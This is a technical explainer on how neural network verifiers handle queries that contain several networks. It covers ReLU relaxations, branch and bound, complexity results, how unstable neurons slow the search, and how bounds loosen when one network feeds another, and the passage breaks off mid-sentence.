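# Solver cost and bound looseness when neural network verification queries contain several networks

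## How a verifier answers a query, and what changes when it contains several networks

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. The tools that do this, called verifiers, need the property written as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. This is easy for "no small change to this image changes its label" but hard for "the car slows down when there is a stop sign ahead", because someone would have to define, at the level of pixels, every position, shape and angle a stop sign can have. Anyone who could write that definition could use it to detect stop signs and would have little need for a neural network to do so.

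Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, get around this by putting a second network inside the property. Let f be the network under verification, which maps a camera image x to one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. Let g be a specification network, a separate classifier trained only to recognise stop signs. The property is then short:

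if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A proof of this covers the images that g labels as stop signs, which may not be the images that contain stop signs, so the proof's usefulness depends on g's accuracy. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't make the same mistakes.

To check such a property, a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input x inside the allowed region for which g(x) = "yes" and f(x) is some command other than "decelerate". This search problem is the query. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the result is SAT. If it shows that none exists, the result is UNSAT and the property is proved. A query with two or more networks, like this one, is a stacked query.

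### What makes the search hard

These networks alternate two kinds of step. A linear step computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, plus constants. Each sum z then goes through a ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With linear steps alone, the search would be a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Adding ReLUs makes the problem NP-hard, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*.

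Before searching, a verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each ReLU's input z, valid for all network inputs in the region. If l is at least 0, the ReLU's output is z, and if u is at most 0, its output is 0. Either way, the ReLU is stable and behaves like a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, because the bounds allow its output to be either z or 0.

For an unstable ReLU the usual move is to replace the bent line by a simpler set that contains it, a relaxation. The standard one has three linear constraints:

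output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle contains every true input-output pair of the ReLU, but also many false ones. At z = 0 the real output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). That is an error of up to 0.5 with bounds of −1 and 1, and up to 5 with bounds of −10 and 10. Looser bounds on z therefore make the triangle bigger, which loosens the bounds on everything computed afterwards.

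The fastest way to compute l and u is interval arithmetic, which takes the range of each input, works out the range of each sum, clips it at zero, and repeats this layer by layer. The resulting bounds are often very loose, because the method treats neurons as if they could reach their extremes independently. In a toy network from Bunel and colleagues, two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−2, 2]. The hidden values are a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), the output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove y > −5. Interval arithmetic puts a and b each between 0 and 4, so it guarantees only y ≥ −8. But a and b can't both be 4, since a = 4 requires x₁ + x₂ = 4 and b = 4 requires x₁ + x₂ = −4.

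The triangle constraints keep that connection. Write s for x₁ + x₂. Then a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2, the two s terms cancel, and a + b ≤ 4 whatever s is. Hence y ≥ −4, which proves the property. It is also the exact minimum, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 2. (The paper prints −3 for this bound, which must be a slip.)

Getting such bounds from a general linear-programming solver is slow for large networks. The CROWN family of methods, on which many current verifiers build, uses substitution instead and keeps most of the benefit. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic step. Each unstable ReLU gets one line above it, the slanted top edge of the triangle, and one line below it, αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the output, the method replaces each ReLU by its lower line if the weight on it is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative.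 It then substitutes the linear layer behind that ReLU, and repeats both steps until the output has a lower bound that is a linear function of the inputs alone. This function is easy to minimise over a box of inputs, by setting each coordinate to one end of its range.

According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of the leading tools, one such pass takes about as much computation as a backward gradient pass in training. It also runs well on graphics processors. The slopes α are free choices, so newer versions tune them by gradient ascent to tighten the result. Using the triangle with a proper solver can still give a tighter result for the same l and u, because the triangle keeps both lower edges, while CROWN uses only one lower line.

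### Branch and bound

Suppose the property is "this output is always positive". If the computed lower bound is positive, the verifier has proved the property. If the bound is negative, the property may be violated, or the relaxation may be too loose to prove it. An incomplete verifier stops here and returns "unknown". A complete verifier keeps going and, given enough time and memory, always finds a proof or a counterexample.

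Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the whole query. If the bound doesn't settle it, the verifier splits the query into two subproblems that together cover every case, and bounds each one. It discards the subproblems whose bounds are good enough and splits the rest again. The search ends when no subproblems remain, or when a candidate input is confirmed as a counterexample on the original, unrelaxed network. In the pipeline that Li and colleagues describe, a fast gradient-based attack runs first, to avoid trying to prove a property that a quick search can disprove.

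There are two quite different things to split on.

A ReLU split picks one unstable ReLU and considers z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately. In each half that ReLU is linear, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. Once every unstable ReLU has a fixed sign, the subproblem is an ordinary linear program, so the search always ends, though in the worst case it visits every combination of signs first. The bounding method also has to use the constraints that splits add, and plain CROWN can't. For example, if x and y both range over [−1, 1] and an earlier split has fixed x − y ≥ 0, CROWN can't use that fact when it bounds another neuron. Wang and colleagues added the split constraints through Lagrange multipliers (the "beta" in beta-CROWN), and their verifier ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver.

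An input split divides the input region, such as by halving the range of one coordinate. It's simple, it never produces a contradictory subproblem, and the smaller region tightens the bounds in every layer. This works well for a controller with five inputs, but halving one pixel's range in an image with thousands of pixels achieves almost nothing, and Bunel and colleagues found input splitting inadequate for large networks. Several tools switch between input and ReLU splits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

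Whether branch and bound makes a verifier complete depends on what it splits. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two runs of the same network and split on the sign of the difference between matching neurons. The individual ReLUs stay relaxed, so their method can run out of splits while false alarms remain, and they call it incomplete.

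### A small query by hand

A simplified version of the stop-sign property has a single pixel x between −1 and 1 as its input. The detector is g(x) = ReLU(x), and it detects a stop sign when g(x) ≥ 0.6. The controller is f(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5), and the car brakes when f(x) > 0.25. A counterexample is therefore an x with g(x) ≥ 0.6 and f(x) ≤ 0.25.

The verifier relaxes both ReLUs. The detector's ReLU has bounds −1 and 1, so it is unstable, and its triangle relaxation gives g ≤ (x + 1)/2. The controller's ReLU has bounds −2.5 and 1.5, so it is also unstable, and its relaxation gives f ≥ 0 and f ≥ 2x − 0.5. These constraints allow a counterexample at x = 0.25, where g can be as high as 0.625, which is enough for a "yes", while f can be 0. The real detector outputs 0.25 at that point, far too low for a detection, so the counterexample is spurious. The relaxed query can't exclude it, so the proof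 attempt fails.

The verifier now splits on the sign of x, the input to the detector's ReLU. If x < 0, then g is exactly 0 and can't reach 0.6, so this half contains no counterexample. If x ≥ 0, then g is exactly x, so a detection requires x ≥ 0.6. Then 2x − 0.5 is at least 0.7, f is at least 0.7, and the car brakes, so this half contains no counterexample either. The result is UNSAT after one split. The controller's ReLU was unstable at the start but never needed to be split.

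That short proof used the fact that g ≥ 0.6 when reasoning about f, which not every encoding does. Li and colleagues rewrite "A implies B" as "not A, or B" and accept a region once the bounds show that one of the two holds throughout it. Here, the bounds must show either that g < 0.6 throughout the region or that f > 0.25 throughout it. After a cut at x = 0, the region [0, 1] passes neither test, since g can be as high as 1 and f as low as 0. A second cut at x = 0.5 completes the proof, because g is at most 0.5 below the cut and f is at least 0.5 above it. The extra cut adds little work in this toy example, but in a query with two real networks, how well the verifier connects them will matter a lot.

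### Three ways to combine networks

A solver that works on constraints can treat a second network as additional constraints. Xie and colleagues write one set of constraints for f and another for g, then give the solver the conjunction of the two. Their Neuro-Symbolic Verifier needed no substantial change to the core of the existing solver beneath it. File formats were a bigger obstacle. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, assumed one network with one input and one output, so people first merged their networks into a single model file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the merged file is not the one anybody deploys, and that merging prevents solvers from reusing bounds between copies of the same network. Their new version allows several networks in one query, and VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, began using it this year.

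Stacked queries come in three basic shapes.

When networks are connected in series, the output of one is the input of the next. In the VNN-COMP benchmark cGAN, for example, a generator takes a distance and a few random numbers and produces a camera image of a vehicle that far ahead. A second network, the discriminator, takes that image as input. The generator has only five inputs, but the bounds on every ReLU in the discriminator depend on what the verifier could establish about the generator.

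When networks share an input x, the property relates their outputs. The stop-sign query is one example. Another is checking whether two networks of different design compute the same function up to an error of ε, which one might want to do before replacing a large network with a smaller one.

The remaining shape consists of copies of one network on related inputs. The standard example is global robustness, which Fukuda and colleagues define to mean that for any two inputs in the region that differ by at most ε in every coordinate, a chosen output of the network differs by at most δ. For an adaptive cruise control, this means that similar traffic situations never lead to very different commands. The verifier needs two copies of the network because both inputs can vary. Ordinary local robustness needs only one copy because one of the inputs is a fixed, known image. The copies have identical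 weights, so facts about one can carry over to the other, and Roy and colleagues gave their format a keyword that marks two networks as equal for this purpose.

Real queries often mix these. To show that a controlled system settles down, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every time step. With a controller π and a dynamics model f, the condition is V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x). If all three are networks, the left side chains them together, and the right side is a second copy of V applied directly to x.

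The formula that ties the networks together can also add cases for the verifier to check. Take the arg max condition "the class with the highest score is c". In the "if" part it adds no cases, because it is just a list of linear inequalities requiring c's score to be at least as high as each of the others. In the "then" part the verifier looks for a violation, so some other class must score at least as high as c, and each other class is a separate case. With the 43 classes of a German traffic-sign dataset, that makes 42 cases. Distances behave the same way. Xie and colleagues measure the distance between two vectors by the largest difference in any coordinate. Requiring it to stay below ε takes two linear inequalities per coordinate. Requiring it to exceed ε means that at least one coordinate must differ by more than ε in one direction or the other, so two vectors of ten scores give 20 cases.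 A verifier can also build these logical connectives into the network as extra layers, since max(a, b) equals b + ReLU(a − b), but the cases then become additional ReLUs, which may be unstable like any others.

A verifier handles a query containing several networks the same way it handles a single network. It computes bounds, splits the problem into cases, and computes bounds again. Whether it finishes in reasonable time depends on how much more searching the added ReLUs and connectives cause, and on how much looser the bounds become. Bounds loosen when one network's relaxation error flows into the next, or when two networks read the same input and the verifier no longer accounts for the shared input.

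## How added networks enlarge the search

Suppose network f has U_f unstable ReLUs and network g has U_g. The input to each unstable ReLU can be positive or negative, so f alone allows up to 2^U_f sign patterns and g alone up to 2^U_g. Each pattern leaves one linear program to solve.

If f and g belonged to two unrelated queries, the verifier could solve one and then the other, checking 2^U_f + 2^U_g patterns in the worst case. It can't separate them in a stacked query, because a counterexample is a single input x that meets the conditions on both f and g. The verifier may have to check every pattern of f with every pattern of g, so the worst case is 2^U_f × 2^U_g = 2^(U_f + U_g) combined patterns.

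With 20 unstable ReLUs in each network, the two separate queries have 2^20 + 2^20 activation patterns, or about 2.1 million. The stacked query has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. Solving one linear program per pattern, at a thousand per second, would take about 35 minutes for the separate queries and 35 years for the stacked query. Adding a third network with 20 unstable ReLUs multiplies the stacked query's count by about a million.

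The verifier has fewer combinations to check if the property rules out most of one network's patterns. In the stop-sign property, a counterexample needs g(x) = "yes". If only 50 of g's million patterns allow a "yes", the verifier has to check those 50 with each pattern of f, or about 52 million combinations. A detector that outputs "yes" in few patterns therefore adds much less work than its ReLU count suggests, provided the verifier works through g first.

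A general-purpose solver that treats each ReLU as a plain "either/or" can end up with 2^n subproblems for n ReLUs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report that they and others had seen this exponential growth in experiments and concluded that the approach works only for very small networks.

### No known shortcut for the worst case

There is strong reason to doubt that any algorithm can avoid going through the patterns on every query. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies the search for a counterexample as a decision problem. Given a network with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLUs, and linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs, all with rational coefficients, the problem is to decide whether some real-valued input satisfies the input inequalities and produces an output that satisfies the output inequalities. This problem is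 NP-complete, so an algorithm that solved every such query in polynomial time would prove P = NP.

Katz and colleagues had already stated this result in 2017, but both halves of their proof had gaps.

The first half is that the problem belongs to NP, meaning that a "yes" answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the evidence. But a counterexample consists of real numbers, which might take a huge number of digits to write down, and they gave no argument that a short one always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the sign pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked by solving one linear program. Standard facts about linear programs also imply that if a counterexample exists, a short one does.

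The second half is that the problem is at least as hard as everything else in NP. The proof translates 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false variables (or their negations) to hold, and the task is to find values that satisfy all the clauses. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause without negations it computes

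1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 1 if any of the three inputs is 1 and 0 if all are 0. For a negated variable, 1 − x takes the place of x. The network adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

The hard part is restricting the inputs to 0 or 1, since a network also accepts values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. When ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, the result is 0, so the constraint allows 0.5. Sälzer and Lange instead require ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ to be 0. This expression equals |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

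They also show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of activation patterns is then also bounded by a constant.

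Two networks that share an input, or that run in series, can count as one larger network in this theorem. Adding a specification network therefore makes the instance bigger but doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class.

The exponential time hypothesis is the assumption, stronger than P ≠ NP, that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), each refuted it in October 2026. Lower bounds on verification time that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported by it, but they may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out about such results in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. NP-completeness results still hold, and a faster 3-SAT algorithm doesn't by itself give a fast ReLU verifier. Translating a query into 3-SAT may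 add many variables, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

### Why real searches are smaller

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, their verifier, on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so about 2 × 10^90 sign patterns are possible. Reluplex still proved several properties of these networks. It lets a candidate solution violate some ReLUs temporarily, repairs the violations one by one, and splits on a ReLU only if repeated repairs fail, so many ReLUs never needed a split.

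One reason this can work is that most sign patterns can't occur. Take a network with two inputs and 40 ReLUs in its first layer. Each ReLU reads a weighted sum of the two inputs, so its sign changes along a straight line in the plane. The 40 lines cut the plane into regions, and each region has one sign pattern. The first line makes two regions. Every later line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the k-th line falls into at most k pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. The total is at most

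1 + (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1 + 40 + 780 = 821.

So at most 821 of the 1.1 trillion patterns exist.

The limit on activation patterns also depends on how the networks are connected. Suppose the 40 ReLUs are split evenly between f and g, with one hidden layer each. If f and g share the two inputs, all 40 boundaries are straight lines in the same plane, and the limit is still 821. If g feeds f, the boundaries of f's ReLUs are straight only within each region of g. The 20 lines of g make at most 211 regions, and f can cut each of them into at most 211 pieces, so the limit is 211 × 211 = 44,521, more than fifty times as high. Extra layers inside one network have the same effect.

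A verifier can rule out an impossible pattern only after proving it impossible, and with loose bounds it may split many more times before it does.

The other saving comes from splits that stabilize more than one ReLU. In the one-pixel stop-sign query, the detector's ReLU receives x and the controller's receives 2x − 0.5, with x between −1 and 1. Suppose the solver splits on the detector's ReLU. When x < 0, the controller's ReLU receives a value between −2.5 and −0.5, so the split in one network also stabilizes the ReLU in the other. When x ≥ 0, the controller's ReLU receives a value between −0.5 and 1.5 and stays unstable. That leaves three activation patterns instead of four.

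*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents VeriStable, a verifier built around finding neurons that were unstable over the whole region but have become stable partway through the search. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that the verifier never has to branch on such a neuron. Each one it finds halves the number of patterns left in that subproblem.

For this to work across networks, the verifier must recompute f's bounds using the constraint from the split in g. That was easy in the example because the split was directly on the input. A split deep inside g puts a complicated condition on x, and a verifier that stores only a range for each input loses most of that condition.

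### Input dimension and input splits

For a single layer of n ReLUs over d inputs, the limit on the number of regions is

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 40 ReLUs and two inputs this is 821. Doubling the ReLUs to 80 raises it to 3,241, about four times as many. Keeping 40 ReLUs and going from two inputs to five raises it to 760,099, more than nine hundred times as many. With 40 or more inputs, all 2^40 patterns can occur. Three extra inputs can therefore cost far more than 40 extra ReLUs, and an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

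Input splitting depends even more directly on dimension. Cutting each of five input ranges into ten slices gives 100,000 boxes, which a fast bounding method can handle. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image would give 2^784 boxes, or roughly 10^236.

But the number of boxes in such a grid doesn't depend on the number of ReLUs. A specification network g that shares a five-dimensional input with f makes each box take more computation to bound, and may require a finer grid, though it adds no input dimensions to split. It does add all of its unstable ReLUs as candidates for ReLU splitting. Input splitting is therefore more attractive for low-dimensional stacked queries than for f alone. It also helps with networks in series if the first has few inputs, as in cGAN, where a five-input generator produces an image with many pixels.

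Global robustness is harder to search because its two network copies take different inputs, so five input coordinates become ten. Writing the second input as x + δ can limit the added search, since each coordinate of δ stays within ±ε, a range often so narrow that splitting it would gain little.

ReLU splitting works better than input splitting when the input has many dimensions or when a few ReLUs cause most of the looseness. It removes the relaxation error at a ReLU entirely, while an input split usually only shrinks it. Suppose a ReLU's input is x₁ − x₂ on a square. Its sign changes along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. If the verifier splits the square into a grid of boxes, the boxes on the diagonal contain both signs however fine the grid is, so the error from their triangle relaxations shrinks but never reaches zero.

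Input splits usually follow one coordinate, but Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut along any hyperplane. A verifier could then cut where the input to a first-layer ReLU is zero, which makes the input split the same as a split on that ReLU. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons simultaneously, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

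### What makes ReLUs unstable

All of these counts are based on the number of unstable ReLUs, which depends on the query as well as the networks. The same ReLU can be stable in one query and unstable in another.

A wide input region is the most obvious cause. Suppose a first-layer neuron reads 784 pixels through weights with an average size of 0.05. In a local robustness query where each pixel may move by 0.01 either way, the neuron's sum moves by at most 784 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.39, from its midpoint. If every pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, the sum moves by up to 19.6. A neuron with a midpoint value of 2 is therefore stable in the first query and unstable in the second. Better bounds wouldn't help, because interval arithmetic is already exact for a single weighted sum over a box, so the neuron does take both signs.

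Queries with specification networks tend to have wide input regions. The stop-sign property covers every image that shows a stop sign, so the verifier may have to start from a box that contains every possible image. The condition g(x) = "yes" may restrict the query to a tiny part of this box, but only g describes that part, so the verifier can't use the restriction until it has partly analyzed g. As a result, f can also have more unstable ReLUs than it would in a query about small changes to one image.

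Depth also causes instability, because looseness in the bounds carries over from layer to layer and a wider computed range is more likely to include zero. A neuron can therefore count as unstable only because its bounds are loose.

When networks run in series, the second network starts with bounds that are already loose. The toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows how this creates extra cases. Suppose that its hidden values, a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(−s) with s between −4 and 4, are the outputs of one network, and the next network has a ReLU with input 5 − a − b. If the verifier passes on only the separate ranges, 0 to 4 for each, this input appears to lie between −3 and 5, so the verifier treats the ReLU as unstable and may split on it. But a + b never exceeds 4, so the input is always at least 1, the ReLU is always active, and one half of the split is empty. Ten such ReLUs would multiply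 the worst-case number of cases by 1,024, although none of the added cases can occur.

A verifier can remove false instability by computing tighter bounds, but removing real instability requires a smaller region, a split, or a different network. Training methods that favour stable ReLUs aim to produce such a network.

### Choosing what to split

One good split can settle many ReLUs, so the order of splits strongly affects the size of the search. Verifiers score each unstable ReLU with a heuristic and split on the one with the highest score.

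CROWN-style bounds give a simple score for choosing which ReLU to split. When a ReLU has a negative weight w in the backward pass, the constant term of its triangle's upper edge lowers the output's lower bound by |w| × (−ul/(u − l)). Splitting the ReLU removes that loss, so the product roughly estimates how much the split would improve the bound. A ReLU with bounds −1 and 1 and weight −4 scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, while one with bounds −10 and 10 and weight −0.1 scores 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The verifier therefore splits the first, even though the second's triangle is ten times as tall. Slower heuristics try splitting each of the best few candidates and compare the resulting bounds. *Learning to Split* instead uses reinforcement learning to guide the choice.

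Such scores are harder to compare when a query contains several networks. In the encoding that Li and colleagues use for "A implies B", the verifier tries to show that g < 0.6 or that f > 0.25. Neurons in each network can affect only that network's bound, so the two groups are scored on different outputs, which may have different units. Multiplying g's output and its threshold by ten leaves the query unchanged but makes every neuron in g score ten times higher. A heuristic that picks the largest score would then favor splitting neurons in g for no good reason. Dividing each score by the remaining distance between the bound and its threshold would remove this dependence on units.

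For networks in series, the simple score has a different weakness, which is that it counts only the loss at the ReLU itself and ignores how a split tightens bounds in later layers. A split in an image generator might stabilise dozens of ReLUs in the classifier behind it and still get a low score. Counting these indirect effects takes more computation per split, but the benefit grows with the length of the chain.

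There is evidence that choosing splits jointly helps when a query contains two copies of one network. Fukuda and colleagues' method splits on the difference between matching neurons, which makes it incomplete. It solved 67 ACAS Xu instances, while two versions that split individual neurons solved 9 and 12. It also needed about 30% fewer subproblems and cut the average time ratio by more than half. On a traffic-sign benchmark, the three performed about equally as long as the number of splits was small. But the method needs matching neurons, which a controller and a stop-sign detector of different design don't have, so these gains may not carry over to specification networks.

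### Measuring the effect of unstable ReLUs

*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a tool that adds unstable ReLUs to a network without changing the function the network computes. Researchers can use it to measure how much harder unstable ReLUs make verification. They can't measure this by comparing small and large networks, because large networks differ in many other ways.

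It does so by replacing a stable neuron with three others. In the paper's example, a neuron reads z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Then z lies between 3 and 7, so the ReLU is always active. ReluSplitter picks an offset inside that range, here 4.5, and builds

p = ReLU(z − 4.5), q = ReLU(4.5 − z), and the output ReLU(p − q + 4.5).

Since p − q always equals z − 4.5, the output is exactly ReLU(z), as before. But p's input ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and q's from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. The example network goes from two unstable ReLUs to four, and from 2² to 2⁴ possible patterns. But only half of those 16 patterns can matter, because p and q have opposite inputs and are never both positive. A verifier that takes this into account has twice as many patterns to search as before, rather than four times as many.

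The replacement also makes the network larger, which could by itself slow a verifier. Li and Nguyen therefore made a control version of each network with the same number of extra neurons but no extra instability. Its two new neurons receive positive fractions of z that add up to z, so they have the same sign as the original neuron and stay stable.

The experiments used four VNN-COMP benchmarks, keeping only instances that verifiers could already solve within 60 seconds (ACAS Xu) or 120 seconds (the rest). The time limit for the modified versions was three times as long. In the fully connected networks, the tool split the always-active neurons of the first ReLU layer, and in the convolutional ones it split every filter of that layer. Each instance's time is the median of five runs with different random seeds. Slowdown is the new time divided by the original time, minus one, so 0 means no change,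 1 means twice as long, and a negative number means a speed-up.

| Benchmark (instances) | Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156) | alpha-beta-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 55.59 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 5.72 |
| | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 3.91 |
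| MNIST_FC (41) | alpha-beta-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
| | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 | 19.04 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 |
| | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 |
| Oval21 (86) | alpha-beta-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |
| SRI_ResNet (67) | alpha-beta-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 |

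On MNIST_FC, a set of fully connected digit classifiers, the extra neurons alone changed the mean time only modestly, while the unstable ones made every verifier at least six times slower on average, so nearly all of the slowdown there comes from instability. The control is less convincing on SRI_ResNet, where alpha-beta-CROWN solved the original and destabilised versions efficiently but timed out on some control instances, and Li and Nguyen don't explain why.

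The medians are far below the means because many of the instances were trivial. On these, the verifier spends most of its time loading libraries and reading files, so a slightly longer proof adds little to the total. Harder instances slowed down more, as expected if the search grows exponentially. The time limit also hides some of the slowdown. On MNIST_FC, NeuralSAT solved all 41 destabilised instances, but nnenum timed out on 1, alpha-beta-CROWN on 3 and Marabou on 13. Li and Nguyen reran 55 destabilised instances from Oval21 and SRI_ResNet that had timed out for alpha-beta-CROWN or NeuralSAT, this time with a 20-minute limit. Only 7 became solvable, although the originals had all taken less than two minutes.

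Alpha-beta-CROWN hardly slowed down on ACAS Xu. This may be because the networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region and never branch on the new ReLUs. The choice of splits also matters. NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN compute bounds with the same software library but branch differently, and NeuralSAT timed out on many destabilised Oval21 instances that alpha-beta-CROWN solved. VNN-COMP has since adopted ReluSplitter as a benchmark. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 edition, the benchmark again generated harder versions of older instances and allowed three times the original time for them.

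These slowdowns don't directly show how much adding a specification network would slow a solver. ReluSplitter adds ReLUs in mirrored pairs near the input, and one good split can settle both ReLUs in a pair. A second network's ReLUs are spread over many layers, and few of them mirror each other, so they could well be harder for a solver to handle. But a specification network may rule out most of the input region early, which ReluSplitter's neurons never do.

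The added ReLUs slow verification by loosening bounds as well as by adding cases. When z = 4.5 in the example, p and q are both exactly 0, but the triangle relaxation allows each to be as high as 1.5 × 2.5/4, or about 0.94. The verifier can then only bound the neuron's value between about 3.56 and 5.44, whereas the original network gives exactly 4.5. The bounds on everything after the added ReLUs become looser as a result.

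## How bounds loosen when one network feeds another

When network A feeds network B, a verifier can lose precision inside the networks, at the boundary between them, or both. Inside each network, every relaxed ReLU allows some values that the actual ReLU cannot produce. At the boundary, the verifier has to describe everything A can output. If it uses a box, which bounds each output separately, it discards information about which outputs occur together.

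### Loss at the boundary

Network A takes an input x in [−1, 1] and outputs a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Network B adds them, so the chain computes |x|, whose true range is [0, 1].

The outputs a and b each range over exactly [0, 1], so [0, 1] × [0, 1] is the smallest box that contains A's outputs. The verifier computes a range of [0, 2] for B's output because the box includes the point (1, 1), which A could produce only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. B only adds its inputs and has no ReLU to relax, so all of the error comes from using a box at the boundary between the two networks.

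Linear bounds carried back to x avoid this looseness, for the same reason as in the toy network from Bunel and colleagues. The upper edges of the two triangles, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1 for every x. The lower lines, αx and −αx, add up to 0 if both ReLUs use the same slope α. The resulting bounds are exactly [0, 1], even though both ReLUs are unstable.

A's outputs form an L shape in the plane, with one segment from the origin to (1, 0) and another from the origin to (0, 1). The smallest box around them is the unit square, where the coordinates can sum to as much as 2, but the smallest convex set around them is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the largest sum is 1.

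The triangle isn't always tight enough, because the looseness an interface adds depends on what B computes. Suppose B outputs the smaller of a and b, which a ReLU network can compute as a − ReLU(a − b). This is always 0 on the real outputs, but it is 1/2 at (1/2, 1/2), which the triangle contains, and 1 at (1, 1), which the square contains.

In a control loop, the boundary between networks recurs at every time step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) therefore distinguishes two sources of error. One is ignoring, within a step, how the control command depends on the state. The other is enclosing the possible states in a new box between steps.

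### How the error grows along a chain

Let e be the error in A's interface bounds, meaning the largest gap between any bound and the true minimum or maximum of that output. Let s be B's sensitivity, so that changing each of B's inputs by at most d changes each of its outputs by at most s × d.

Now take the upper bound on one of B's outputs and compare it with the true maximum over everything A can really produce. Replacing A's real outputs by the smallest box around them raises the maximum by some amount m, the boundary loss. The verifier's own box is wider than that smallest box by up to e on each side. Every point in it lies within e of a point in the smallest box, so the extra width raises the maximum by at most s × e. Relaxing B's ReLUs then adds a further amount r. The same argument works for lower bounds, so the error e′ after B satisfies

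e′ ≤ s × e + m + r.

Suppose a chain has k networks with the same sensitivity, each adding the same new error c = m + r, and the input bounds are exact. Applying the formula k times gives

error after k networks ≤ c × (1 + s + s² + … + s^(k−1)).

If s is above 1, this limit grows geometrically. If s is exactly 1, it grows linearly, as k × c. If s is below 1, it never exceeds c/(1 − s), however long the chain. If c is 0, there is no error to multiply, so even a very sensitive chain keeps exact bounds.

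An example that follows the formula exactly is T(x) = 2(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) − 1, which is 2|x| − 1 written as a network. It maps [−1, 1] onto [−1, 1], so the true range stays the same however many copies are chained. Layer-by-layer interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent. For an input range [−1, u] with u at least 1, it gives an upper bound of 2(u + 1) − 1 = 2u + 1, whereas the largest value T really takes there is 2u − 1. Each copy therefore adds a new error of 2. The slopes of T are 2 and −2, so its sensitivity is 2, and the errors run 2, 6, 14 and so on. After k copies the computed range is

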